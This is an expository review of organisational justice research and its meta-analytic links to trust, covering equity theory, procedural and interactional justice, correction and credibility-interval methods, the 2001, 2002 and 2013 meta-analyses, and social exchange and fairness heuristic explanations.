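# Perceived fairness of allocation and trust in teams: the meta-analytic evidence and its application to robots and AI

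## What perceived fairness and trust mean, and how studies of them are combined

Organisational justice is people's perception of how fairly their employer, supervisor or team treats them. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, first in relation to wages and later to almost every decision managers make, including appraisals, promotions, lay-offs and task assignments. Much of this research concerns trust. People who think a supervisor has divided pay, work or credit fairly tend to trust that supervisor, but researchers disagree about why, and about whether perceived fairness or trust comes first. These questions now also apply to machines, since software assigns work and sets pay in some jobs, and experimenters have begun to let robots divide resources among people.

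Fairness here means fairness as perceived by the people affected. Organisational researchers conventionally count an act as just if most people perceive it to be so, as Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) explain at the start of *Justice at the Millennium*, their review of 25 years of studies. A philosopher might instead ask whether a division of pay is just by some outside standard.

### Fair shares

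Distributive justice, or allocation fairness, is the perceived fairness of who gets what. Until 1975 it was nearly the whole of the field, and much of the work on it started from J. Stacy Adams, a researcher at General Electric. Adams (1963), in *Toward an Understanding of Inequity*, described a job as an exchange. The employee brings inputs, such as effort, training, experience and seniority, and receives outcomes, such as pay, status, fringe benefits and the interest of the work itself. To decide whether the exchange is fair, the employee looks at somebody else, usually a co-worker. A chapter that Adams published in 1965 is the usual reference for the comparison in the form of a ratio:

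$$\frac{\text{own outcomes}}{\text{own inputs}} = \frac{\text{other's outcomes}}{\text{other's inputs}}$$

If the two sides match, the employee feels that the exchange is equitable. If they differ, the employee feels some degree of inequity.

The person making the comparison estimates every quantity in the ratio. Adams reports the sociologist Michel Crozier's observation of bank clerks who did identical work for identical wages. The clerks born in Paris were dissatisfied because they counted a Parisian upbringing as an input that deserved payment. The bank's managers knew who came from Paris but saw no reason to pay for it. Outcomes are just as subjective. An employer may provide an office carpet instead of a raise to employees who don't value carpets. What counts as an input also varies between countries. In the Japanese factories of the 1950s that Adams cites, pay depended on age, education,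 length of service and family size, and a skilled worker could earn less than a sweeper.

Adams's ratio expresses the equity rule, that rewards should be proportional to contributions. In the 1970s, Morton Deutsch, Gerald Leventhal and others pointed out that people also divide things equally or according to need. Suppose a team of three earns a bonus of 900. Ana worked 50 hours on the project, Ben 30 and Carla 10, but Ana has urgent expenses of 100, Ben 200 and Carla 600.

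| | Hours worked | Urgent expenses | Share under equity | Share under equality | Share under need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
| Ben | 30 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Carla | 10 | 600 | 100 | 300 | 600 |

Under the equity rule everyone earns 10 per hour, so the ratios match. Under equality Ana earns 6 per hour and Carla 30, and under need Ana earns 2 and Carla 60. Only the equity column is fair by Adams's test, but many teams would be happy with one of the others. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, notes that equity is the usual norm in organisations, and that people accept equality or need as fair when the goal is group harmony or somebody's welfare. Distributive justice in this wider sense is the degree to which the allocator (whoever decides the shares) follows the rule that suits the setting.

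Outcome favourability is how good a result is for the person who receives it, whether or not it is fair. In the table, Ben gets 300 under both equity and equality, so the two divisions are equally favourable to him. He may still think one of them is unfair, depending on whether he believes Carla's 10 hours should earn as much as his 30.

Carla does best under the need rule and may feel awkward about it. Adams expected overpaid people to feel inequity too, though less readily than underpaid people, because they can easily attribute a moderate surplus to good luck. He had no direct evidence for this difference, only observations by Elliott Jaques, who studied pay in Britain. Workers who earned 10 per cent less than the equitable level felt an active grievance and wanted to complain or leave, while those who earned 10 to 15 per cent more felt they were getting preferential treatment, with "underlying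 feelings of unease". People may simply warm to anyone who gives them more, so trust researchers who want to show that fairness matters have to rule that out.

### Fair procedure and fair treatment

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of the way an allocator reaches a decision. The idea came from the study of courtrooms. In 1975 the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker published a book on their simulations of legal disputes. Its central result, as Bobocel and Gosse (2015) describe it in *Procedural Justice*, was that disputants thought a procedure fairer if it let them present their own evidence, even when a judge kept full control of the verdict. Thibaut and Walker called the chance to present one's case process control and distinguished it from decision control, the power to settle the result. Later writers mostly call process control "voice". Thibaut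 and Walker thought people wanted it for a fairly self-interested reason, because it gave them indirect control over the outcome.

Leventhal brought procedure into the study of allocation. In 1980 he proposed six criteria for a fair procedure, based more on reasoning than on data because few people had yet studied procedures for dividing rewards. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, defines each briefly, and they are easy to apply to the bonus. The team leader is consistent if she counts hours the same way for everyone and on every project. She suppresses bias if her friendship with Ana doesn't affect the count. She is accurate if the recorded hours are the hours people worked. The procedure is correctable if Carla can challenge a mistake, and it meets the criterion of representation if all three teammates have a say before the leader decides. The last criterion, ethicality, requires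 the procedure to agree with general moral standards, which would presumably rule out reading private messages to find out who was working.

People don't give all six criteria equal importance. Tyler counted four early studies that compared them, and in all four people relied most on consistency. In interviews with 652 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, Tyler also found that the criteria people used depended on the kind of encounter, not the kind of person. Leventhal expected people to care more about the shares than about the procedure, but other researchers have disputed this ever since.

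Bies and Moag pointed out in 1986 that a decision can follow a sound procedure and still be communicated in an insulting way. They drew four further criteria from MBA students' accounts of looking for jobs: truthfulness, respect, proper questions, and a justification for the decision. They called these together interactional justice, which Jerald Greenberg divided into interpersonal and informational justice in 1993. Interpersonal justice is how respectfully and politely people think the allocator treats them while making and carrying out a decision. Informational justice is how honest and adequate they think the explanations are. A team leader who announces the bonus courteously but refuses to say how she worked it out does well on interpersonal justice and badly on informational justice.

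Researchers argued through the 1990s about whether these are really four separate dimensions, and some combined procedural and interactional justice in a single scale. In 2001 Colquitt published a questionnaire with a separate scale for each dimension. In two independent samples, a model with four factors fitted the answers better than any model with fewer. Matta and Frank (2024), in *Fairness in Leader–Follower Relationships*, still use the four dimensions, alongside an overall judgement of fairness.

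The scales still overlap considerably. Researchers usually measure overlap with the correlation, r, which runs from −1 (a perfect negative relation) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (a perfect positive relation). Colquitt puts the correlation between distributive and procedural justice at between 0.5 and 0.6 in studies that use his questionnaire. An employee who thinks her share is fair will therefore often think the procedure is fair too, and a researcher who asks about only one of them cannot tell which she is reacting to.

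*Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* (Colquitt and Rodell, 2011) prints every item used in its survey of employees about their immediate supervisors. For distributive justice, respondents think of the pay, rewards, evaluations, promotions and assignments they receive and answer four questions on a scale from 1, "to a very small extent", to 5, "to a very large extent". Two of the questions are "Do those outcomes reflect the effort you have put into your work?" and "Are those outcomes justified, given your performance?" All four compare reward with work, which is the equity rule, and none uses the word "fair". An employee whose team shares everything equally, and who thinks that is right, could therefore truthfully give low ratings on this scale. That may not matter much for supervisors and pay, but it is a weakness in research on teams, where equal shares are common.

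### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers use the word trust in two main senses. The older sense is a confident, positive expectation of another party's conduct and motives. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust instead as a willingness to be vulnerable. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and accepts the risk whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

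Vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees avoid the risk of bringing him any. Someone who always keeps the largest share is also predictable, but that gives others no reason to let him divide it. An employee may cooperate smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves her with little at risk. Mayer and colleagues also restricted their definition to trust in an identifiable party that seems to act "with volition", a condition that any supervisor meets but a scheduling program may not.

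Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which consists of three qualities in the other party that invite trust. Ability is skill and competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Their example is a junior employee considering a mentor. A mentor with integrity but no knowledge of the company cannot help much. One who is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee might use the employee's confession of mistakes to benefit the company at the employee's expense. One who is kind but incompetent might do damage by telling the wrong people about the mistakes. They also treated the propensity to trust others in general as a stable trait that differs between people.

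The questionnaires roughly follow these distinctions. Colquitt and Rodell measured ability with items such as "My supervisor is well qualified", benevolence with items such as "My supervisor really looks out for what is important to me", and integrity with items such as "Sound principles seem to guide my supervisor's behaviors". Their trust scale has five items about accepting vulnerability. Respondents say, for instance, whether they would let the supervisor "have complete control over my future in this company", and whether they would give the supervisor the benefit of the doubt if someone questioned his or her motives. Agreement with two of the five items indicates distrust, and one of these two is about wishing for a good way to keep an eye on the supervisor.

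Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, give examples of the alternatives. An item measuring trust as an expectation covers how confident employees are that their superior keeps them fully and frankly informed. Direct measures leave the definition to the respondent, as in "How much trust do you place in your superiors?" Some older expectation scales include items on whether the other party is fair, which is a problem for anyone correlating trust with fairness.

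### How a meta-analysis combines correlations

In a typical study in this field, researchers survey a few hundred employees using one scale for justice and another for trust, then report the correlation between the two. Each result depends partly on who happened to answer. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate the typical correlation and how much it varies. In their 2001 review, Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies of organisational justice in 120 separate meta-analyses.

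Combining studies begins with a search and many judgement calls. For the 2007 review of trust, Colquitt and colleagues found 249 articles and kept 119. They converted experimental results into correlations where they could, and dropped articles that reported only regression coefficients, because those depend on the other variables in the equation. They also excluded studies that had averaged the scores of whole groups, because correlations across teams and across individuals are different quantities. Finally, they had to decide what each scale measured. For example, they put scales of procedural justice in their integrity category.

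Next comes the average. Large samples give steadier estimates, so each correlation counts in proportion to the number of people behind it:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum N_i r_i}{\sum N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people in study $i$ and $r_i$ is the correlation in that study. For example, suppose three surveys of 100, 300 and 600 employees find correlations of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The plain average is 0.37, but the weighted average is 0.44 because the largest survey has six times the weight of the smallest.

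Most meta-analysts in this field then correct for unreliability. People misread items, hesitate between a 3 and a 4, or tick a box carelessly. Random errors of this sort blur the differences between respondents and pull the observed correlation towards zero. Researchers express the reliability of a scale as a number up to 1, usually coefficient alpha, which is high when the answers to the items in a scale agree closely with one another. In the first wave of Colquitt and Rodell's survey it was 0.97 for distributive justice and 0.82 for trust. The corrected correlation is the observed one divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

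$$r_c = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

With an observed correlation of 0.40 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the divisor is about 0.89 and the corrected correlation about 0.45. If both reliabilities were only 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.57. Less reliable questionnaires thus lead to larger corrections, and it is a mistake to compare a corrected figure from one review with an uncorrected figure from another. The formula corrects only for random error. If employees in a bad mood rate both fairness and trust lower, their mood raises the observed correlation, and the correction then increases it further.

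Reviews report two kinds of interval around the average correlation. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about that average. A credibility interval describes how much the true correlation varies between settings, after scatter from sampling error is removed. It is the range estimated to contain a stated share of the true correlations, often 80 per cent.

In a hypothetical meta-analysis of 100 studies, the mean corrected correlation is 0.45. The corrected correlations have a standard deviation of 0.20, partly because of sampling error, and the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the mean is 0.20 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.02, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.49. The 80 per cent credibility interval is 0.45 plus or minus 1.28 times 0.15, or about 0.26 to 0.64. With 400 studies of the same kind, the confidence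 interval would shrink to between 0.43 and 0.47. The credibility interval would not change, because adding studies does not reduce how much the true correlation varies between workplaces.

A confidence interval can therefore be narrow even when the credibility interval is very wide. In that case, the average is well established but is a poor guide to any particular workplace, so researchers look for moderators, which are features of the setting or the method that make the correlation stronger or weaker. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, whose methods Colquitt and colleagues followed in 2007, suggested as a rule of thumb that moderators are probably present if sampling error, unreliable measures and similar artefacts account for less than 75 per cent of the variation between studies.

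## How strong the link is in the meta-analyses

The link between perceived fairness and trust is fairly strong. In the largest meta-analysis, the corrected correlation between distributive justice and trust is 0.45 for trust in a supervisor and 0.54 for trust in an organisation. For procedural justice, the figures are 0.65 and 0.63. These are averages across very different workplaces, and the employees were judging a supervisor or an employer, not a teammate.

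### The first reviews

Two groups of researchers published the first large meta-analyses of organisational justice in 2001. Cohen-Charash and Spector (2001), in *The Role of Justice in Organizations*, combined 190 samples totalling 64,757 people. They concluded that trust was related mainly to procedural justice but also correlated substantially with distributive and interactional justice. They warned that laboratory and field studies did not always produce the same results.

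For the other review, published in 2001, Colquitt and colleagues searched PsycINFO for articles from 1975 to 1999 and looked up ten of the field's most published authors. They found 300 articles and kept 183, excluding 76 that contained no correlation they could use and 41 that reported results in an unsuitable form. The 41 included several of Tyler's studies of how people judge authorities, which reported only regressions or similar models. Their exclusion is a loss for the study of trust, since Tyler had argued in the 1980s that trust in authorities matters because they have so much discretion over rewards.

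Few of the remaining studies measured trust. The correlation between distributive justice and trust was 0.48 across eight samples with 1,735 people, or 0.57 after correction. The correlation for procedural justice was 0.52 across 24 samples with 4,522 people, or 0.61 after correction. However, the procedural category was very broad and included scales about respect and explanations. The corrected correlation was 0.47 in seven samples that measured only voice, 0.62 in seven where people were asked directly how fair the procedure was, and 0.65 in two that used Leventhal's criteria. The estimate from those two samples is almost useless, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around the uncorrected figure ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The review had no estimate for interpersonal justice.

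In 2002 two other researchers published a meta-analysis of employees' trust in their leaders, meaning either the immediate supervisor or senior management. They correlated trust with more than twenty other variables, including three kinds of justice. They searched PsycINFO from 1967 to 2000, along with other databases, and wrote to about 90 colleagues for unpublished data. This gave them 106 samples and 27,103 people. The corrected correlation with trust was 0.58 for distributive justice, 0.68 for procedural justice and 0.71 for interactional justice. These are close to the 2001 figures, but the two reviews covered much the same years and probably share many samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

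### The 2013 review

Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) carried out a new meta-analysis, *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, because research on the subject had grown quickly. A PsycINFO search finds a little over 600 articles on justice or fairness in industrial and organisational psychology journals from 1975 to 1999, and more than 1,600 from 1999 to 2010. They searched PsycINFO, took every article from the reference lists of the earlier reviews, hand-searched the relevant journals from 1999 onwards, and added unpublished papers from recent conferences. The search seems to have ended in about 2010. Out of 1,155 articles they kept 413, which contained 493 independent samples. Published and unpublished studies gave similar results, so there was little sign that journals had favoured large correlations.

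Two of their coding rules affect the trust figures. They accepted only equity-based scales as measures of distributive justice and rejected scales of outcome favourability. They also pooled measures of trust as willingness to be vulnerable with measures of trust as positive expectations.

Unlike the 2001 review, this one separates trust in the supervisor from trust in the organisation. The separation makes sense because many employees trust one but not the other. In seven samples, the corrected correlation between the two kinds of trust was only 0.53.

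| Review | Trust in | Justice dimension | Samples | People | Correlation | Corrected correlation | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colquitt and colleagues, 2001 | Any party | Distributive | 8 | 1,735 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.40 to 0.74 |
| | | Procedural (broad) | 24 | 4,522 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.87 |
| | | Informational | 3 | 487 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| Review of trust in leaders, 2002 | Supervisor or senior management | Distributive | 15 | 3,562 | 0.50 | 0.58 | – |
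| | | Procedural | 30 | 5,972 | 0.61 | 0.68 | – |
| | | Interactional | 9 | 2,161 | 0.65 | 0.71 | – |
| Colquitt and colleagues, 2013 | Supervisor | Distributive | 26 | 7,085 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.65 |
| | | Procedural | 31 | 7,877 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| | | Interpersonal | 8 | 3,588 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| | | Informational | 9 | 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.88 |
| Colquitt and colleagues, 2013 | Organisation | Distributive | 20 | 6,409 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.71 |
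| | | Procedural | 22 | 5,898 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| | | Interpersonal | 7 | 1,967 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| | | Informational | 5 | 1,730 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 to 0.58 |

The credibility intervals for 2001 follow from the standard deviations in that review.

Distributive justice looks more weakly correlated with trust in the 2013 meta-analysis than in the 2001 one, but the difference could easily be chance because the confidence intervals overlap. The 2001 correlation was 0.48, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.57. The 2013 intervals were 0.35 to 0.46 for trust in supervisors and 0.41 to 0.52 for trust in organisations. The 2013 estimates are better supported, with 26 samples for supervisors and 20 for organisations, compared with eight in 2001.

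Trust is also one of the stronger correlates of distributive justice. In the 2013 data, distributive justice had a corrected correlation of 0.49 with commitment to the organisation, but only 0.26 with task performance and 0.21 with citizenship behaviour (helping colleagues or the employer beyond what the job requires). How fairly people feel they are paid is more closely related to their attitudes to the employer than to what they do at work.

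The 2013 review's figures are still the ones to work from, although the surveys behind them date from about 2010 or earlier. Several later meta-analysts have worked on other questions. In *The utility of a multifoci approach to the study of organizational justice*, Rupp, Shao and colleagues (2014) studied which party employees hold responsible for unfair treatment. Karam, Hu and colleagues combined 166 samples with 46,034 people to find out which kinds of leader behaviour make employees feel fairly treated. They measured the relationship between employee and leader by leader–member exchange, a scale of mutual respect and obligation, rather than by trust. This may matter little, because leader–member exchange correlated at 0.90 with trust in the supervisor in the 2013 review, though in only two samples. Matta, Sabey and colleagues (2020) still cited the 2013 review for the link between supervisors'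 fairness and trust.

### What a correlation of 0.45 means in practice

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Distributive justice and trust in the supervisor correlate at 0.45, so they share about 20 per cent of their variance. The other 80 per cent of the variance in employees' trust is related to other factors, such as the supervisor's competence or how trusting the employee is by temperament.

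Percentages of variance are hard to picture, so it helps to count people. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone above the median on perceived fairness is also above the median on trust is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.45, about 65 per cent of employees who rate their share as fairer than the median employee does will also trust their supervisor more than the median employee does. In a company of 1,000 employees, that is about 324 of the 500 with above-median fairness ratings, compared with 250 if fairness and trust were unrelated. For procedural fairness, where the correlation is 0.65, the number would be about 363.

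The correlation is much less useful for predicting how much a particular employee trusts the boss. If an employee's fairness rating is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that their trust is 0.45 standard deviations above average. But the typical error of such guesses is only 11 per cent smaller than if one ignored the fairness ratings and guessed the average for everyone. Fairness ratings could help a company judge which of two large departments trusts its managers more, but a manager who wants to know whether one employee trusts him would do better to ask that employee about trust.

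These calculations use the corrected correlation. The uncorrected correlation of 0.40 gives 16 per cent of the variance and a 63 per cent chance. Colquitt and colleagues follow the convention that an uncorrected correlation of 0.10 is weak, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 strong. By that standard, the link between fair shares and trust in the supervisor is halfway between moderate and strong, and the link with fair procedure is strong. The formula gives the same results when predicting fairness from trust, so we can't tell from these numbers which comes first.

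### How much the link varies

The 80 per cent credibility interval for the correlation between distributive justice and trust in the supervisor runs from 0.26 to 0.65, so the true correlation should be below 0.26 in about one setting in ten and above 0.65 in about one in ten. At a correlation of 0.26, distributive justice and trust share 7 per cent of their variance, and an employee above the median on fairness has a 58 per cent chance of being above the median on trust. At 0.65, they share 42 per cent of their variance, and the chance is 73 per cent.

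The direction of the link is much more certain than its size. The true correlations have an estimated standard deviation of 0.15, so zero lies three standard deviations below the average of 0.45. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, only about one study in 700 would have a true correlation of zero or below. Some of the spread will come from differences between the studies' questionnaires rather than between the workplaces.

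The interval for procedural justice and trust in the supervisor, from 0.36 to 0.93, is harder to take literally. Its average of 0.65 and standard deviation of 0.22 would put about one setting in 18 above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Even a true correlation of 0.93 would mean that the two scales measured almost the same thing. The interval for informational justice and trust in the organisation, from 0.53 to 0.58, may be too narrow, because it comes from five samples, which are too few to show how much a correlation varies.

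Sampling error and unreliable questionnaires explain little of the variation between studies, only 12 per cent for distributive justice and trust in the supervisor. Colquitt and colleagues took anything under 60 per cent as a sign of moderators, a more lenient threshold than Hunter and Schmidt's 75 per cent, and 50 of the 56 main correlations in their review fell below it. There is one hint that a few unusual studies may account for much of the variation. In the 2002 review of trust in leaders, the researchers removed the most extreme samples one at a time, and the remaining variation for distributive justice stopped being statistically significant after they had removed at most a fifth of the 15. They couldn't tell what was unusual about those samples, or whether the test had simply lost power.

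### Whether fairness and trust concern the same party

Justice researchers generally expected the fairness of a party to best predict a person's relationship with that same party, and some had formalised this as the "target similarity model". For example, an employee who thinks that the company's pay scheme is unfair but that her supervisor shares out the work fairly should distrust the company and trust the supervisor.

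The 2013 review gave the idea surprisingly little support. Colquitt and colleagues made 20 comparisons between supervisor and organisational fairness, across all four justice dimensions and five measures of the employee's relationship with the supervisor or organisation. They counted a difference as significant only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap. The only significant difference was for trust in the supervisor, which had an uncorrected correlation of 0.61 with the supervisor's procedural justice and 0.41 with the organisation's.

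That test is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which can find a difference even when two 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly. Trust in the organisation correlated at 0.55 with the organisation's procedural justice and at 0.42 with the supervisor's, and the intervals overlap only from 0.47 to 0.49. If the two sets of samples are independent, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error, which would normally count as significant, although the lower figure comes from only three samples. In six of the seven comparisons involving trust that can be made from the review, the correlation is higher when the fairness and the trust concern the same party. So the expectation was probably right for procedures, and the effect may be modest elsewhere.

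For fair shares, though, it makes almost no difference. Distributive justice correlated with trust in the supervisor at 0.40 when the questions were about the supervisor and at 0.39 when they were about the organisation. The 2002 review points the same way. Its researchers did not sort the fairness questions by party, but they did compare trust in the immediate supervisor with trust in senior management:

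| Justice dimension | Correlation with trust in the immediate supervisor | Correlation with trust in senior management |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Procedural | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Interactional | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Interactional justice shows the largest gap, as one would expect, since a supervisor is clearly responsible for their own rudeness, while it is often unclear who decided an employee's pay. Employees may also see the supervisor as representing the company, and Colquitt and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which many did.

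Procedural justice correlates more strongly than distributive justice with trust in the supervisor, at 0.65 against 0.45 after correction. But 23 of the 31 procedural samples measured the supervisor's own fairness, compared with 10 of the 26 distributive samples. The gap widens to 0.69 against 0.44 among samples that measured the supervisor's fairness, and nearly disappears, at 0.48 against 0.42, among those that measured the organisation's. An employee's trust in her boss thus seems more closely related to how the boss makes decisions than to the company's procedures. Because the justice dimensions overlap, regressions that include them together compare them better than separate correlations do.

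Rupp and colleagues saw more value in naming the party whose fairness is being judged. Across the justice literature, they found that perceptions of a particular party's fairness predicted employees' reactions better than perceptions sorted only by type of justice. The two reviews are partly compatible, because a question about "my supervisor" could be better than one about "procedures" in general even if the answer predicts trust in the supervisor and trust in the company about equally well.

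### Single events, gender and other moderators

Some studies measure the perceived fairness of one event, such as a pay rise or a round of lay-offs, and others that of the supervisor or company in general. General impressions did not consistently correlate more strongly with trust, although Colquitt and colleagues had expected them to, reasoning that trust depends on a history of fair treatment and the expectation of more. For distributive justice, the corrected correlation with trust in the supervisor was 0.46 for general impressions and 0.42 for single events, and the correlation with trust in the organisation was 0.54 for both. For procedural justice, the correlations were higher for single events (0.69 against 0.61 for supervisors and 0.64 against 0.54 for organisations), though the confidence intervals overlapped.

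One difference is large enough to pass their test, but it is in the opposite direction to the one expected. Interpersonal justice in a single event had an uncorrected correlation of 0.68 with trust in the organisation, compared with 0.46 for general impressions. The higher figure comes from only two samples, totalling 233 people, so it is weak evidence. Still, nothing in the trust results suggests that fairness and trust are linked only after people have seen a long record of fair decisions. This is useful for research on machines, in which experimenters often show people only one or a few decisions.

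At a reviewer's request, Colquitt and colleagues tested three more moderators. They compared decisions about one employee, such as an appraisal, with decisions about a whole group, such as a restructuring. They also compared situations where people could gain something with those where they could only avoid a loss, and early judgements, such as those of job applicants, with more settled ones. They could run these tests on only some of the relationships, and few of the differences were significant.

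Gender has little or no effect on the link between fair shares and trust. Cohen-Charash and Spector had found that demographic characteristics had little to do with how fair people thought their treatment was, but men and women who give the same ratings might still react differently. *Gendered Reactions to Organizational Justice*, a master's thesis from Purdue University, is a meta-analysis of those reactions. It found that men and women reacted much alike, except that procedural and interactional justice correlated more strongly with trust in the supervisor, and with leader–member exchange, among women. The thesis does not list distributive justice among the exceptions. It also suggests that the effects of justice may depend on how "masculine" a national culture is, which roughly means how much people prize competition and achievement.

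Most of the variation therefore remains unexplained, as Colquitt and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that some of it comes from combinations of unfairness, since an unfair share may do more damage when the procedure is also unfair. They also point to personality, since some people are much more sensitive to inequity than others. But every workplace has both kinds of people, so meta-analysts can't detect this effect by comparing the averages of whole studies.

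### What the 2013 review left out

Colquitt and colleagues were studying how employees react to authorities, so they excluded studies of fairness between coworkers. None of the correlations in their 2013 review would apply to teammates who divide a bonus among themselves without a leader. The 2002 review does not cover this case either, because its researchers excluded trust in peers and subordinates.

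They also excluded scales of overall fairness, because they wanted separate results for each dimension. The review therefore cannot show whether an employee's overall judgement correlates with trust more strongly than any single dimension does, or adds nothing beyond procedural justice. Third, they excluded studies of how fairly somebody else was treated, so the review does not cover employees who see a colleague cheated and draw conclusions about the boss.

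Finally, they left out studies that reported only team-level results. *Fairness at the Collective Level* is a separate meta-analysis of justice climate, a team's shared sense of fairness, but it relates that climate to how well the team works. The same rule removed studies that follow the same people from day to day. The pooled correlations therefore show that employees who feel more fairly treated than other employees also trust more, but not whether an employee trusts her supervisor more in weeks when he has been fair.

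## Four explanations of why fairness and trust go together

Researchers explain the correlation between perceived fairness and trust in four main ways, each of which would explain the following example differently. Ruth leads a small team on a hospital ward and draws up its roster. Everybody wants the weekday mornings, and Ruth gives most of them to Ana. Ben, who joined a few weeks ago, works nights and weekends. When the hospital surveys its staff, Ben gives low ratings to both the fairness of his shifts and his trust in Ruth.

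Because the roster was unfair, Ruth may not have earned the goodwill that fair treatment would have brought her. Ben may have used the roster as a clue to what kind of person she is. He may already have distrusted her, and judged the roster more harshly as a result. Or he may just have been tired and fed up when he filled in the form.

### Fair treatment as a favour to return

Researchers who expect fairness to produce trust most often rely on social exchange theory, which the sociologist Peter Blau set out in 1964. Blau distinguished economic exchange, in which both sides settle the terms beforehand, from social exchange, in which people do each other favours without agreeing on what they will get in return. Ben's wages are an economic exchange. If he stays an hour late because the ward is short of staff, that is a social exchange. His contract doesn't oblige Ruth to make it up to him, so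 he needs some trust in her to stay. Blau thought that the exchanges themselves build this trust, writing that "the gradual expansion of exchange transactions promotes the trust necessary for them" (quoted in Colquitt and Rodell).

Dennis Organ extended Blau's idea to fairness in 1990, when he suggested that a supervisor's fair acts are themselves benefits that employees feel obliged to return. Four years later, Mary Konovsky and Douglas Pugh added that fair treatment also signals how the supervisor will make decisions in the long run.

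Suppose Ruth had asked everyone for their preferences and then rotated the mornings. Ben would have felt that he owed her something, because his contract didn't promise him that consideration. He might have repaid her by staying late. He would also have had reason to expect a fair roster next month, so he could have stayed late without first asking what he would get for it. That readiness to take a risk is trust in the sense of willingness to be vulnerable. As things are, Ben doesn't owe Ruth a favour, and he has good reason to think she wouldn't repay one.

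The theory fits some kinds of fairness better than others. People don't usually feel indebted to someone who pays them what they have earned, so a roster that gave Ben his due should create little obligation. Colquitt and Rodell draw on a classification by Uriel and Edna Foa, who divided the things people exchange into love, status, information, money, goods and services. The value of some of these depends heavily on who provides them. Ben values Ruth's respect because it comes from her, whereas money is worth the same from anybody. Consultation, explanations and respect should therefore create more obligation than fair shares do. A fair share can still work as a signal, because this month's roster is evidence about next month's.

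Konovsky and Pugh (1994), in *Citizenship Behavior and Social-Exchange*, tested part of this chain on 475 hospital employees and their supervisors. They proposed that a supervisor's fair decision-making leads employees to trust the supervisor, and that this trust leads them to help beyond what the job requires. The data fitted this model, but they would also fit other explanations in which trust comes between fairness and helpfulness. The study also measured trust as positive expectations of the supervisor, not as the willingness to take risks that Blau's argument depends on.

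### Fairness as a shortcut

Fairness heuristic theory, developed by Allan Lind, Kees van den Bos and their colleagues, starts from a problem that Lind called the fundamental social dilemma. People gain a lot by joining groups and accepting somebody's authority, but doing so lets that person exploit or reject them. If Ben takes the night shifts without complaint, Ruth may give him the mornings when his turn comes, or she may conclude that he is the person to give nights to.

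Ben can't observe Ruth's motives, so he judges whether she is trustworthy by how she treats people. Van den Bos, van der Velden and Lind (2014) describe citizens in the same position in *On the Role of Perceived Procedural Justice in Citizens' Reactions to Government*. Citizens seldom have direct information about whether they can trust a government agency, so they rely on how fairly its officials seem to treat them. Fairness is easier to judge than benevolence because the rules are familiar. Within a fortnight Ben can tell whether Ruth asks people before she posts the roster and whether she applies the same rule to everyone.

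Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, describe three phases in this process. People first look for evidence that an authority is trustworthy and, if they find little, use fairness as a substitute. They then quickly form an overall judgement of how fair the authority is, in which the earliest information counts most. After that, they interpret events through that judgement instead of weighing each one afresh. This saves thought, but a mistaken first impression can last. If Ben decides in his second week that Ruth is unfair, he may suspect an ulterior motive when she later gives him Christmas off.

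Any kind of fairness can supply the first impression. Procedure often does, because people seldom know what others received. A rejected grant applicant, for instance, can't easily compare their application with similar ones. With a roster on the wall, though, Ben can see Ana's shifts next to his own. If he sees the roster before he learns how Ruth drew it up, his judgement should depend mostly on the shares. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1997), in *Procedural and Distributive Justice*, tested this idea in two experiments. They varied whether the procedure was accurate, whether the outcome was favourable, and whether participants learned about the procedure or the outcome first. They found, in the words of the paper's subtitle, that what is fair "depends more on what comes first than on what comes next".

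Another experiment tested whether people use fairness in place of missing information about whether they can trust someone. Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998), in *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?*, asked people to imagine applying to a committee for a grant. Some participants learned that they could trust the committee completely, some that they couldn't trust it at all, and some learned nothing about it. The fairness of the procedure had the largest effect on satisfaction among those who had learned nothing. This is good evidence that fairness matters more to people who don't know whether they can trust the decision-maker, but it doesn't show that fairness changes trust, because the experimenters decided what participants knew about the committee's trustworthiness.

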